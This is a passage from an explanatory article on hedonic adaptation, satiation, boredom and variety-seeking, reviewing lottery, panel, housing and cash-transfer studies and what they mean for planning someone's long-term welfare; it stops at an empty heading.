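# What boredom and hedonic adaptation research implies about optimizing human welfare

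## What are hedonic adaptation, satiation, boredom and variety-seeking?

People get used to lasting changes in their lives (hedonic adaptation), tire of pleasures they repeat (satiation), become bored, and look for variety (variety-seeking). Psychologists, economists and consumer researchers study these tendencies. They matter to anyone who plans for another person's welfare over a long period, because what someone enjoys at the start may be a poor guide to what they will enjoy later.

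Suppose a woman has to arrange the next thirty years for her brother, who can no longer do so himself. She spends a week with him and notes, accurately, that he loves lasagne, an old detective series and a morning swim, and that a house near the sea delights him. She buys the house and arranges for lasagne, the series and a swim every day until he is seventy. Yet by Thursday he may be leaving half the lasagne, and by the third year he may hardly notice the sea. He may spend his afternoons restless, unable to find anything that holds his attention. Given a menu, he may order a soup he likes less than lasagne because he had lasagne yesterday.

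### Four tendencies

The uneaten lasagne is an example of satiation, the fall in enjoyment of a stimulus as a person repeatedly experiences it over minutes to weeks. Some researchers call it hedonic decline. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, describes a cycle in which consumption lowers liking and time away raises it again. So how much someone wants a thing today depends on how much of it they have had, what else they have had, and how long ago. Time away usually reverses satiation, though not always quickly.

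Hedonic adaptation is the fading, over months or years, of the effect that a lasting change in circumstances has on how people feel or rate their lives. It applies to bad changes as well as good ones, and it may happen to the brother's pleasure in the sea. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, define the term more broadly to include any process that weakens the long-term emotional impact of circumstances, such as when a wheelchair user's arms grow stronger, someone who can no longer play tennis takes up Scrabble, or a worried person keeps busy at work. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* also uses the term for a range of processes.

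Lyubomirsky (2011) adds the condition that the stimulus must be constant or repeated. Her examples range from a new mansion to dialysis three times a week, so her definition also covers some repeated events. A planner still has good reason to distinguish adaptation from satiation, because a week without lasagne may restore the taste for it, but people can't take regular breaks from being disabled or rich.

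Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be engaged in something and failing to be. *The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a state in which a person cannot focus attention on the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity requires, notices this, and blames the surroundings. Repetition often causes boredom, but a lecture can bore someone who has never heard it before. A person can also lose their liking for a song without being bored, by turning to something else. Boredom ends when the person changes activity or becomes absorbed in the current one.

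Variety-seeking is choosing something different from what one chose before, sometimes giving up a better-liked option to do so. Satiation is one reason people do this. Redden gives the example of a diner who tires of a favourite restaurant and goes to another that they generally like less. He also points out that some people have little chance to choose variety for themselves, such as small children who eat what their parents cook. The brother has little chance to choose it either.

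| | What it is | Time scale | What reverses or ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | A change in feeling | Minutes to weeks | Rest from the stimulus |
| Boredom | A feeling | Minutes to hours | A change of activity |
| Hedonic adaptation | A change in feeling, or in how people rate their lives | Months to years | Nothing, as a rule, while the new circumstance lasts |
| Variety-seeking | A choice | From one choice to the next | Does not apply |

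### A simple model of adaptation

Many theories of adaptation rest on a reference level: the standard, shaped by past experience, against which a person judges present conditions. In the version that Frederick and Loewenstein set out, the reference level moves part of the way towards recent conditions each day:

today's reference level = a × yesterday's conditions + (1 − a) × yesterday's reference level

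The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation. In the simplest case, a person's feeling equals today's conditions minus today's reference level. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week with *a* at 0.5, using numbers that could represent, among other things, a salesman's daily encyclopedia sales. He has long sold three a day, so that is his reference level. On Tuesday he sells five and is pleased, with a feeling of +2. On Wednesday he sells twelve, and his feeling rises to +8. By Friday he is back to five, but Wednesday's sales have raised his reference level to six, so the same five sales now produce a feeling of −1. If he keeps selling five a day, the disappointment shrinks to −0.5 on Saturday and −0.25 on Sunday.

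Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant to the formula to represent the pleasure or pain that an average experience brings. Without it, the formula would imply that no unchanging condition can stay pleasant, yet many experiences are good without any comparison. An average pizza, for example, can still taste good. The constant is large for pizza and small for something like an exam mark, which people judge mostly by comparison. A planner who knew only how fast people adapt would therefore not know how much pleasure remains after they have adapted.

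Frederick and Loewenstein also separate a shift in the reference level from desensitization, a general dulling of response. They imagine a new prisoner in a seven-foot cell, so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. If his reference level shifts, he becomes less unhappy and starts to care about the two extra feet. If he becomes desensitized, he is also less unhappy, but he cares less about any difference between cells. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, note that researchers disagree on whether desensitization should count as adaptation at all. The "set point" in their title is the personal level of well-being that some theories hold people return to after any event.

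### Measuring well-being

Researchers need a measure of well-being to tell whether an effect on it fades, and the two main measures can move differently. Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidance for national statistics offices. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives a standard wording: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The question is meant to measure a considered judgement rather than the respondent's mood at that moment.

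Affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment or day to day. The OECD's questions ask how much of the previous day the respondent felt happy, worried, calm, sad and so on, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) recommends this short period because people reporting on longer stretches rely on memory, which can mislead them, and a question about how they feel in general asks for another judgement. The guidance keeps good and bad feelings on separate scales, since someone can have plenty of both in one day. It also recognises a further component, eudaimonia, which covers whether people find what they do worthwhile and meaningful.

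The brother could rate his life at 8 because he is safe, well housed and close to his sister, and still have felt low for most of yesterday. Which answer she should use to judge how well he is doing depends partly on what well-being is. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charitable programmes by their effect on well-being, matches measures to philosophical theories in *Converting MHa and SWB to WELLBYs* (2025). Hedonism, the view that well-being consists in feeling good, fits questions about affect. Desire theories, which say it consists in getting what one wants, fit life satisfaction best. Objective-list theories, which count goods such as knowledge or achievement, fit eudaimonic questions, though only roughly.

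Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the typical spread of scores among people, because different surveys use different scales. They usually divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation within the groups (Poldrack 2020, *Quantifying effects*). On the 0–10 scale, one SD is a little over two points. *The Inequality of Wellbeing*, a textbook chapter, gives 2.3 for all the world's adults together, and the Happier Lives Institute uses 2, roughly the average within countries.

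An effect of 0.1 SD is then about 0.2 points. Everyone might score 0.2 points higher, or one person in five might score a full point higher while the others stay the same. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the better-off group would score higher than one from the other group about 53 times in 100. Under the scale that Poldrack reproduces, any effect below 0.2 SD is negligible. But that classification doesn't depend on how long the effect lasts, which can matter more over thirty years than its starting size.

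### Optimizers and what they aim at

An optimizer is any person, institution or system that chooses actions to make some measured or modelled quantity, called its objective, as large as possible. A school cook who plans menus to leave the least food on the plates is an optimizer whose objective is clean plates. A government can also be an optimizer, for example if it chooses policies to produce the most WELLBYs. OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes the WELLBY as a unit for comparing policies, equal to one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

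Adding up well-being over time in this way makes the total depend heavily on the speed of adaptation. An improvement of 0.2 points that lasted thirty years would be worth 6 WELLBYs. If the same improvement lost half its remaining size every year, it would be worth about 0.3. In its estimates, the Happier Lives Institute lets each effect decay to zero and adds up the well-being gained until then.

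People want some things for what they lead to and others for their own sake. A bus ticket has instrumental value because it gets the passenger somewhere. An evening with a friend can have terminal value, since someone may want it even if nothing further comes of it. With curiosity, the two kinds of value can be hard to tell apart. *Boredom and curiosity* (2024), a review of research on both states, distinguishes instrumental curiosity, the desire for information that will soon bring a reward, from curiosity about things with no present use. Checking the forecast before hanging out the washing is an example of the first, and reading about Saturn's rings is usually an example of the second. But knowledge with no present use may prove useful years later, so seeking it does not prove that a person values knowing for its own sake.

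Exploration is trying options to learn about them, and exploitation is using the best option known so far. A newcomer to a town explores when she tries a different café each morning and exploits when she settles on the best one. To an observer, exploration can look the same as variety-seeking caused by satiation. But once there is nothing left to learn, someone who was only exploring would stay with the best café, while someone who tires of any one place would keep switching. So even if an optimizer explores well enough to find a person's favourite option, serving it every day may be the wrong plan, because the person may tire of it.

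### Three ways to leave a tendency out

The sister wants what is good for her brother, but her plan could go wrong because she pictures him in ten years with the tastes he has today. Economists use the term projection bias for predicting one's own future tastes as if they would stay close to one's present tastes, and a planner can make the same mistake about someone else. In *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, Baucells and Sarin model how a person's preferences shift with separate levels of satiation and habituation, and they compare the enjoyment a biased forecaster predicts with the enjoyment that follows.

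The salesman's week gives a rough idea of the gap. If he kept selling twelve encyclopedias a day from Wednesday to Sunday, a forecaster who took Wednesday's +8 as typical would expect a five-day total of 40. The reference-level formula gives 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 15.5. Better information about how people change would correct this kind of error.

Better information would not help if the objective itself were wrong. Suppose the sister foresees that her brother will be bored every afternoon, but she judges her success by his life satisfaction, which stays at 8. His boredom then has no effect on her choices. Adding more measures might not fix this. The OECD's extended set of affect questions covers feeling happy, worried, calm, sad, angry, joyful, tired and stressed, and whether the person smiled or laughed a lot, but not feeling bored. Boredom could still lower the scores for happiness,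 for example, but a planner who relied on those answers could not tell it from other causes.

She might also change her brother. A doctor could prescribe a sedative that leaves him content with the same afternoon for thirty years. That would make her forecast right, and the score on her objective might clearly rise. Even without drugs, people sometimes form what philosophers call an adaptive preference, a preference or contentment that comes from adjusting to poor options, and a planner who offers only poor options for long enough may produce one without meaning to. Whether changing him in this way would wrong him or help him is a question about value that she can't settle with accurate forecasts or high scores.

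### What it would mean for well-being to depend on them

People could need one of these tendencies as a means to well-being. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that adaptation may protect the body from the damage that prolonged fear or stress can do, and may keep people alert to changes they can still make, as with the prisoner who begins to care about a larger cell. *Boredom and curiosity* compares boredom to hunger, as an unpleasant signal that pushes a person to look for something they lack. On this view, losing the tendency would be dangerous in the same way as losing the sense of pain, but anything else that did the same job would be an adequate replacement.

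A tendency might instead be part of a good life in itself, so that a life without it would lack something even if all its useful effects remained. The strongest version of this view is that a future without boredom would be worthless. A more modest version would be that a life with some restlessness and variety is better, other things equal, than one of unchanging contentment.

Or well-being might not depend on the tendency at all. For example, satiation with a favourite song could just be a nuisance that people would be glad to lose. The answer may differ between the four tendencies, and even between cases of the same one. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation can help or harm people, depending on the psychological details and the setting.

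The value of boredom also depends on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, boredom counts only as a bad feeling and a cause of later feelings, so it could be useful but never good in itself. On a desire theory, it matters whether people want to remain capable of boredom. An objective-list theorist could count variety or discovery as good in itself.

A wrong prediction is a mistake on any of these views. If the brother tires of lasagne, he needs other meals, whether or not tiring of it is valuable. But the views differ on what the objective should include. If boredom is only a means, the objective can leave it out as long as it fully counts everything boredom leads to, including how it feels. If boredom is part of a good life, that objective will miss something, however good the forecasts are. The answer matters most in the case of the sedative. The drug would be an improvement if his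 boredom served no purpose, a risk if it served a purpose that nothing else could, and a loss in itself if being able to get bored was part of what made his life go well.

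## Do people get used to lasting changes in their lives?

If people got used to every change in their circumstances, a planner could not make anyone happier for long. The best-known theory of adaptation implies roughly this. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) traces the theory to Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who compared the pursuit of happiness to a treadmill in 1971. On their account, people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to a neutral state. They stop noticing their circumstances much as they stop noticing a smell, which leaves their attention free for whatever is new. They keep pursuing the next promotion or relationship because they wrongly expect it to make them happier for good.

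Most people are not neutral, however. Diener and colleagues cite a survey of many countries in which 80% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. In set-point theory, people return to their own level of happiness instead of to neutral. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, two psychologists who studied twins, proposed the best-known version in 1996, arguing that people largely inherit this level. Tellegen and others had earlier found that identical twins raised apart were much more alike in well-being than fraternal twins raised apart. Circumstances can still matter despite such findings, just as height runs in families but a generation that eats better grows taller.

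Both theories imply that well-being should return to its earlier level while the new circumstance is still in place. Recovery alone does not show this, because a widow who remarries may recover completely without ever getting used to living alone, and a man who loses his job may cheer up only because he has found another.

### The lottery winners and accident victims of 1978

Brickman later tested the idea with Coates and Janoff-Bulman. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events than the comparison group did. The researchers had predicted this because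 they expected ordinary pleasures to seem dull next to the thrill of winning.

Psychologists came to cite the study as evidence that neither fortune nor disaster has much lasting effect on happiness. Diener wrote in 1984 that lottery winners were no happier than other people and that paralysed people were no less happy. The second claim is wrong. When Diener and colleagues re-examined the 1978 figures, they found that the accident victims were about 0.75 SD less happy than the comparison group, a gap most psychologists would call large.

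The 1978 sample was too small to show whether winning the lottery changed people's happiness. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) converts the 1978 result into a gain of 0.014 standard deviations (SD) for every $100,000 won, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.025. For the average prize of about $1.18 million, the estimated gain is roughly 0.17 SD, with a plausible range from a loss of about 0.4 SD to a gain of about 0.7 SD. The study could therefore have missed a benefit from winning almost as large as the harm from paralysis.

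In Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a textbook chapter from 2026, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack points out that the 1978 study also measured people only once, so it could not show anyone adapting, and that nobody replicated it. He also calls the prizes modest, though they averaged more than a million dollars. An outsider might have expected the accident victims to rate their happiness at 1 out of 5, but their actual average of 2.96 shows only that the outsider misjudged life with paralysis. To learn whether the victims had adapted, researchers would need to know how they felt before the accident and soon after it.

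### Following people through major events

Panel studies provide information about people before and after a change in their lives. Researchers interview the same people every year for decades, and in a large enough sample some will marry, lose a job or fall ill between interviews. Much of the evidence comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a national survey.

The German data are evidence against a fixed set point. Diener and colleagues describe an analysis of 17 years of data in which life satisfaction changed significantly between the first and last five years for 24% of respondents, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9%. The analysis does not show what caused these changes, so researchers have also studied particular events.

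People seem to get used to being married, but they may stay more satisfied than they were before living with a partner. Richard Lucas and colleagues found that Germans became more satisfied around the time of their wedding and then, fairly quickly, returned on average to their earlier level. But many German couples live together for years before they marry, so that earlier level may already include the benefit of having a partner. Schimmack cites later work by Anke Zimmermann and Richard Easterlin, who found that single people became more satisfied when they moved in with someone. Their satisfaction rose again shortly before the wedding and then fell back, but only to the level they had reached while living together.

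Schimmack then compares people by whether they had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016. Those with a partner in all three years averaged 7.27 on the 0–10 scale, and those without one in any of those years averaged 6.70. People who had found a partner by 2012 and still had one in 2016 averaged 7.30, and people who had found one only by 2016 averaged 7.31. If the benefit of a partner wore off within a few years, the people who found one earlier should have been less satisfied than those who found one later. But the comparison is between different people, and contented people may find it easier to attract and keep a partner.

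People who had a partner in 2012 but not in 2016 had an average satisfaction of 6.36. Those who had lost a partner before 2012 averaged 6.71, almost the same as people who had been without a partner throughout. People seem to get over the loss itself within several years but stay less satisfied for as long as they are without a partner.

Widowhood follows a similar course, but more slowly. In the work that Diener and colleagues review, widowed people recovered more from their lowest point than people who had divorced or lost a job, but the recovery took about eight years and was not quite complete. New relationships may explain some of it, since 18% of the widowed people in the German survey had a partner in 2008.

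Unemployment is harder to reconcile with either theory. In the studies Schimmack reviews, life satisfaction drops when people lose their jobs, stays low while they are out of work and rises when they find work again. The reference-level model wrongly predicts that people slowly get used to being jobless, and that they then feel unusually good when they find a job because their standard of comparison has fallen. Earlier studies suggested that unemployment lowers life satisfaction long after people return to work, but later studies with better controls did not confirm this.

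In the German data, unemployment lowers satisfaction with household income by about one point and with housing by about 0.6, and has weaker effects on satisfaction with health, social life and leisure. Schimmack concludes that lost income accounts for most of the damage. This would help explain why the damage lasts, because an unemployed person has to manage on less money every month.

Disability can also have lasting effects. Using German and British national panels, Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and found little sign of adaptation. People officially certified as 100% disabled rated their lives 1.2 SD lower than before, more than two points on the 0–10 scale. Many participants were old, however, and their health may have kept getting worse. Someone whose health declines each year has no stable condition to get used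 to, so the result is weaker evidence about a young person who loses a leg and is otherwise healthy.

Schimmack gives more weight to Kathleen Bogart's finding that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later. How long people had been disabled mattered less than whether they were born with the disability. If time alone brought adaptation, people who had been disabled for decades should have caught up. Schimmack's explanation is that people who become disabled as adults have already formed an idea of a good life that assumes an able body, and they may never completely revise it.

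Feelings can recover faster than life satisfaction. In one study of spinal cord injury that Diener and colleagues cite, patients reported strong negative emotions a week after the accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. This is compatible with a lasting fall in life satisfaction, since a person can often feel happy and still judge that life is worse than it was.

Schimmack and Nakazato tracked Germans from five years before they moved house to five years after. People's satisfaction with their housing fell before the move, jumped when they moved and was still above its starting level five years later. Their life satisfaction hardly changed throughout.

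This could mean that housing matters little, but Schimmack thinks it more likely that people asked about their whole life think of their relationships, work and health, and forget the house because it is always there. If so, the sister in the earlier example could have been right to buy the house by the sea even if her brother's life satisfaction never rose, though she could not tell this from his life satisfaction alone.

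### When chance decides who benefits

People who marry or change jobs differ from people who do not, and panel studies can only partly correct for this. Lotteries and experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who gets money or a house.

Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draws they had entered. They compared players only with others who had the same chance of winning each prize, for example people of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets in the same month. They published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, and the invitation letter did not mention lotteries. Most prizes were modest, so the results depend mainly on prizes between $100,000 and $800,000.

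Each $100,000 in prize money raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, or about 0.07 points on the 0–10 scale. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $500,000 would raise it by a little under 0.4 points. The effects on self-reported happiness and on mental health questionnaire scores were less than half as large, at 0.016 and 0.013 SD, and neither was clearly different from zero. The winners judged their lives to be better, but there is little evidence that they felt much better from day to day.

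The gain in life satisfaction did not shrink with time. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 SD per $100,000, higher than the overall figure, although early and late winners may differ in other ways. This is strong evidence against complete adaptation but weak evidence against partial adaptation, because nobody answered the survey within five years of winning. The Swedish data would look the same if winners had gained three times as much in the first year and lost most of it by the fifth. The winners' circumstances also stayed better, since they spent the money gradually and cut their working hours only a little.

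*The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) analysed an experiment that does cover the first two years. TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds small prefabricated houses for families who live in shacks of cardboard, tin and plastic, usually with dirt floors. A TECHO house has 18 square metres of raised floor and keeps out the rain, but it has no bathroom, kitchen or running water. The charity could not afford to build for everyone, so it held a lottery among 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. Some researchers, including Frederick and Loewenstein, had suggested that people do not adapt to changes that meet a basic need such as shelter, so one would least expect these families to adapt.

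About 16 months after construction, people in households that had won the lottery were around 40% more likely to be satisfied with their quality of life than people in households that had lost. They were also 54% to 97% more likely to be satisfied with their floors, walls, roof and protection from rain. At about 24 months, the gain in satisfaction with quality of life was 60% smaller and the gains for the parts of the house were 41% to 55% smaller, though all were still above zero.

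The two dates come from different settlements, because TECHO built in some about eight months before others and the researchers then surveyed them all at once. The families who got houses were chosen at random, but the order of the settlements was not. Satisfaction was similar in the early and late settlements before building began, so the comparison is reasonable, though weaker than following the same families over time.

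In the published *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) forecast that the whole gain would be gone after 28 months. Schimmack's chapter presents this forecast as something the researchers observed. The forecast depends on the shape of the decline. A straight line through the 16-month and 24-month results reaches zero at about month 29, but if the gain lost the same proportion every month, about a quarter of the 16-month gain would be left at month 28. Results from only two dates are not enough to determine which pattern is correct. Schimmack also writes that the gain in satisfaction with housing persisted, but about half of it had gone by 24 months.

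### Two cash experiments with opposite results

In the early 2020s, researchers in the United States and Germany ran similar trials in which they gave randomly chosen adults aged 21 to 40 monthly payments for three years, with almost no conditions. Well-being improved in both trials, but the improvements disappeared after the first year in the American trial and outlasted the payments in the German one.

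| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000, who received $50 a month | 1,580, who received small fees for completing surveys |
| Household at the start | About three people on average | One person |
| In paid work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Rise in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Effect on employment | A fall of 4.1 percentage points in labour market participation | No fall in participation |
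| Saving | Little or none on balance | More than a third of the payments |

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the American recipients felt less stress than the comparison group in the first year, by almost a tenth of an SD, but the difference was gone by the second. Over all three years, the results rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 SD. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for life satisfaction and affect, which were higher than in the comparison group in year one and not significantly different in year two. By the end the estimates were slightly negative, though this could easily be chance.

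Vivalt and colleagues connect the result to the hedonic treadmill, but adaptation is a less obvious explanation because food security followed the same course. In the first year, recipients were much better able to afford the food they needed, but by the end they could afford it no better than the comparison group. People can get used to having enough to eat, but that should not make them report that they are running short again. So some of the material advantage may have disappeared along with the good feelings. Miller and colleagues note that recipients were paying more rent and had larger monthly debt payments, which they may have had trouble keeping up. Wages for low-paid workers were also rising fast in those years, which could have helped the comparison group catch up.

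*escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats adaptation as a strong candidate for why the gains faded, but raises two other possible explanations: regret, and unhappiness that the payments would end. Unhappiness about the payments ending might explain the slightly negative estimates in year three. It fits year two less well, because the gains had already faded by then even though at least a year of payments remained.

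In Germany, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*) surveyed all participants every six months during the payments, then 6 and 18 months after the last one. According to the March 2026 version of their paper, the payments raised life satisfaction by 0.426 SD. That figure combines a general question with ratings of areas such as income, sleep and leisure. On the general question alone, the rise was 0.351 SD, or roughly 0.7 points on the 0–10 scale. Mental health improved by 0.306 SD and sense of purpose in life by 0.250 SD.

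These effects stayed fairly level for three years. On an index that combines all three, the effect was 0.379 SD during the payments, 0.331 SD six months after they ended and 0.362 SD a year after they ended. The two later effects average 91% of the effect during the payments. By contrast, the gap in satisfaction with income between recipients and the comparison group shrank from 0.68 SD six months into the payments to 0.35 SD at the end of the third year, while recipients were still receiving the same amount. After the payments stopped, the gap was no longer significant.

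The effect persisted after the payments ended, so it does not show that people fail to adapt to a higher income. The recipients may still have had their savings. The payments led them to save about €455 more a month, or some €16,000 over three years. While the payments lasted, they also spent more time with friends and, by one estimate, slept about 20 minutes longer each night. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that such changes became self-sustaining.

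### Why the two trials might differ

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the trials, even though the German one had only 107 recipients. Even at the lower end of its plausible range, the German effect on mental health is about 0.16 SD, several times the largest average effect consistent with the American data. The small sample is a bigger problem for the claim that nothing faded, because the researchers could easily have missed a modest decline from one survey to the next.

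The answers might also be biased. More than two million people signed up for a place in the German trial, and the comparison group knew they had missed out. Disappointment could have made them gloomier, which would make the recipients look happier by comparison. General life satisfaction did fall in the comparison group, by 0.076 SD. If disappointment caused all of that fall, it would explain about a fifth of the difference between the groups on that question. Recipients might also have exaggerated their well-being to help the cause, since the charity that paid for the trial campaigns for a basic income. There is little sign that they did, because at the end they supported a basic income no more than the comparison group did.

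Bohmann and colleagues give most weight to recipients' control over the money. The German recipients lived alone when the trial began and could spend it as they liked, whereas American recipients usually had a family to consider. A thousand dollars split among three people is also much less for each. These differences could well explain why the American effect was smaller, but not why it faded, because the households were about the same size in year one, when the payments did improve well-being.

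They also point to the German safety net. Near-universal health insurance and stronger protection at work may have left German recipients free to spend the money on holidays, friends and savings. The American recipients do not seem to have used much of their money for medical bills, since they spent only about $20 a month more on care than the comparison group. They more plausibly spent it on rent and debt. Employment might matter too, if the Americans who gave up work lost social contact and routine along with their wages.

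The difference in saving may explain why the two trials had different results. A German recipient who finished the trial with €16,000 more in the bank was more financially secure than before and would stay so until the money was spent. The Americans added at most about $2,000 to their assets and took on $1,000 to $2,000 of extra debt. If saving is the main reason, the two results are consistent on adaptation, because in both trials well-being improved for as long as people's finances were more secure. But the trials also differed in country, household size and employment, so we can't tell from these two results which difference was decisive.

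The German team's suggestion that regular payments limit adaptation better than a single large sum looks doubtful. The American payments were just as regular, and the gains still faded. In the Swedish lottery, Lindqvist and colleagues found clear gains only among people who had won a lump sum, not among those who had won a monthly income. The monthly prizes were larger on average, which makes the two groups harder to compare, but the result doesn't support the German team's suggestion.

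### What predicts fading

Whether people get used to a change probably depends mostly on whether it keeps affecting what they do each day. Unemployment and being single have lasting effects because an unemployed person goes without wages every month and someone without a partner comes home to an empty flat. A wedding, however, is over in a day, and after a year or two a new house is mostly a place to sleep. Schimmack reaches much the same conclusion, and adds that a grand country house may matter less in the end than the daily drive to work. But he is explaining results he already knew, so the rule still needs to be tested on events whose outcome is not yet known.

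A second reason effects fade is that people's standards rise, which seems especially likely with money. In both Sweden and Germany, the effect on people's satisfaction with their finances shrank over time, even though life satisfaction held up. This is puzzling for Sweden, because Lindqvist and colleagues found that satisfaction with finances statistically accounted for 73% of the effect on life satisfaction, and the lottery prizes had little effect on satisfaction with health, friends or home. If better finances kept life satisfaction up, the two effects should have declined together. The German recipients, by contrast, reported other improvements that could have sustained their life satisfaction as the pleasure in the income wore off.

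The gains from an improvement can fade for poor people too, as they did for the families in the TECHO houses. Whether an effect lasts does not depend simply on whether the change was good or bad. Unemployment and disability have some of the most persistent effects, but people recover from much of the pain of a divorce, and the benefit of having a partner seems to last.

Finally, the same event affects people differently, and the differences do not always depend on how severe the event is. Schimmack notes that people whose spinal injuries have paralysed their arms and legs are no less satisfied with their lives than people who have lost only the use of their legs. The best predictors of their satisfaction are whether they have enough money and how healthy they feel. Someone planning for a newly paralysed relative would therefore learn more from that person's income and health than from the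 average course of adaptation, and may be able to improve both.

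## When satisfaction recovers, are people better off or only answering differently?

A satisfaction score that falls after a loss and then recovers is the usual evidence that someone has adapted, but the recovery can have several causes. Suppose a keen amateur cellist who rates her life 8 out of 10 loses most of her hearing. In the next three years she rates her life 4, 6 and 8, though her hearing has not improved.

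Her feelings may have recovered. She was miserable for the first year, and by the third her days are as pleasant as they used to be.

Or her standards may have fallen. Suppose she rates her life 8 when it meets her expectations, and one point lower for each point it falls short. Her circumstances drop from 8 to 4 and stay there. At first she still expects a life with music in it, an 8, so she rates her life 4. As she gives up on music, her expectations fall to 6 and then to 4, and her rating returns to 8 for a life she would once have thought poor.

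She may also be using the answer scale differently, which is called scale shift below. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe it with a formula:

reported score = (satisfaction − k) / d

Here satisfaction is measured in steps of the person's original scale, *k* is the level she now calls 0, and *d* is the length of each new step. At first, *k* is 0 and *d* is 1. Suppose the cellist's satisfaction stays at 4, but she meets people at the hospital whose lives are far worse and starts to reserve the bottom of the scale for lives like theirs. If *k* falls to −2 and then −4 while *d* stays at 1, she reports 6 and then 8.

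Finally, music may no longer come to mind when she rates her life as a whole. Suppose her answer is a weighted average of her satisfaction with music, which has fallen from 8 to 0, and with everything else, which is still 8. She answers 4 if music counts for half, 6 if it counts for a quarter, and 8 once she no longer thinks of it, though she would still rate music 0 if asked about it.

| What changes | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
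|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good her days feel | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *or* the life she expects, while her circumstances stay at 4 after the loss | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| *or* the level she calls 0, while her satisfaction stays at 4 after the loss | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| *or* the weight of music in her answer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Her reported score** | **8** | **4** | **6** | **8** |

If she has only changed how she uses the scale, she is just as dissatisfied in year three as in year one. If her expectations have fallen, she really is more satisfied, though people can disagree about whether she is better off. If she forgets music only for the half-minute the survey takes, its loss may still spoil her evenings. But if she seldom thinks about it at all, her feelings have probably recovered too.

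Real answers can be just as hard to interpret. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, retells the case of a man early in chemotherapy who said his illness limited his hobbies "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could not garden at all, had turned to reading, and said his illness limited him "a little". He may have found that he liked reading nearly as much, or just stopped counting gardening as a hobby.

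### Checking what patients report

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe several attempts to find out whether sick and disabled people are as content as they report. In one, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half that it came from a university surveying people in the area. If patients overstated their satisfaction to their doctors, the clinic group should have given higher ratings, but the two groups' averages did not differ.

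The same experiment bears on whether people forget their illness when they rate their lives. Satisfaction with life correlated more strongly with satisfaction with health in the clinic group than in the other group, so the call had probably reminded patients of their illness. Yet they rated their lives no lower. Patients could have both thought more about the disease and played it down, so that the two effects cancelled out, but that would be a coincidence.

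Another study measured mood instead of asking people about their lives as a whole. For a week, dialysis patients and healthy people carried devices that beeped at random times and recorded their mood. The difference between the groups was small, which suggests that the patients' feelings had largely recovered. Fabian thinks such measures are less prone to scale problems, though he does not think mood is all there is to well-being.

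Loewenstein and Ubel also looked for scale shift directly. People with diabetes or emphysema rated life with their own illness higher than healthy people did. If the patients were only giving higher ratings in general, they should have rated other misfortunes higher too, so the researchers had everyone rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. Patients and healthy people used the scale in much the same way, but patients ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the rest of the list, which a general shift of the scale could not explain.

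The result may not hold for every kind of rating. Older people, for instance, set a lower standard for "perfect health" than younger people do, so they report less decline than they otherwise would. *It must be awful for them* found that raters' own health affected how they distinguished milder conditions from more severe ones. Still, for chronic illness, the evidence suggests that people really do feel better again.

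### Would they go back?

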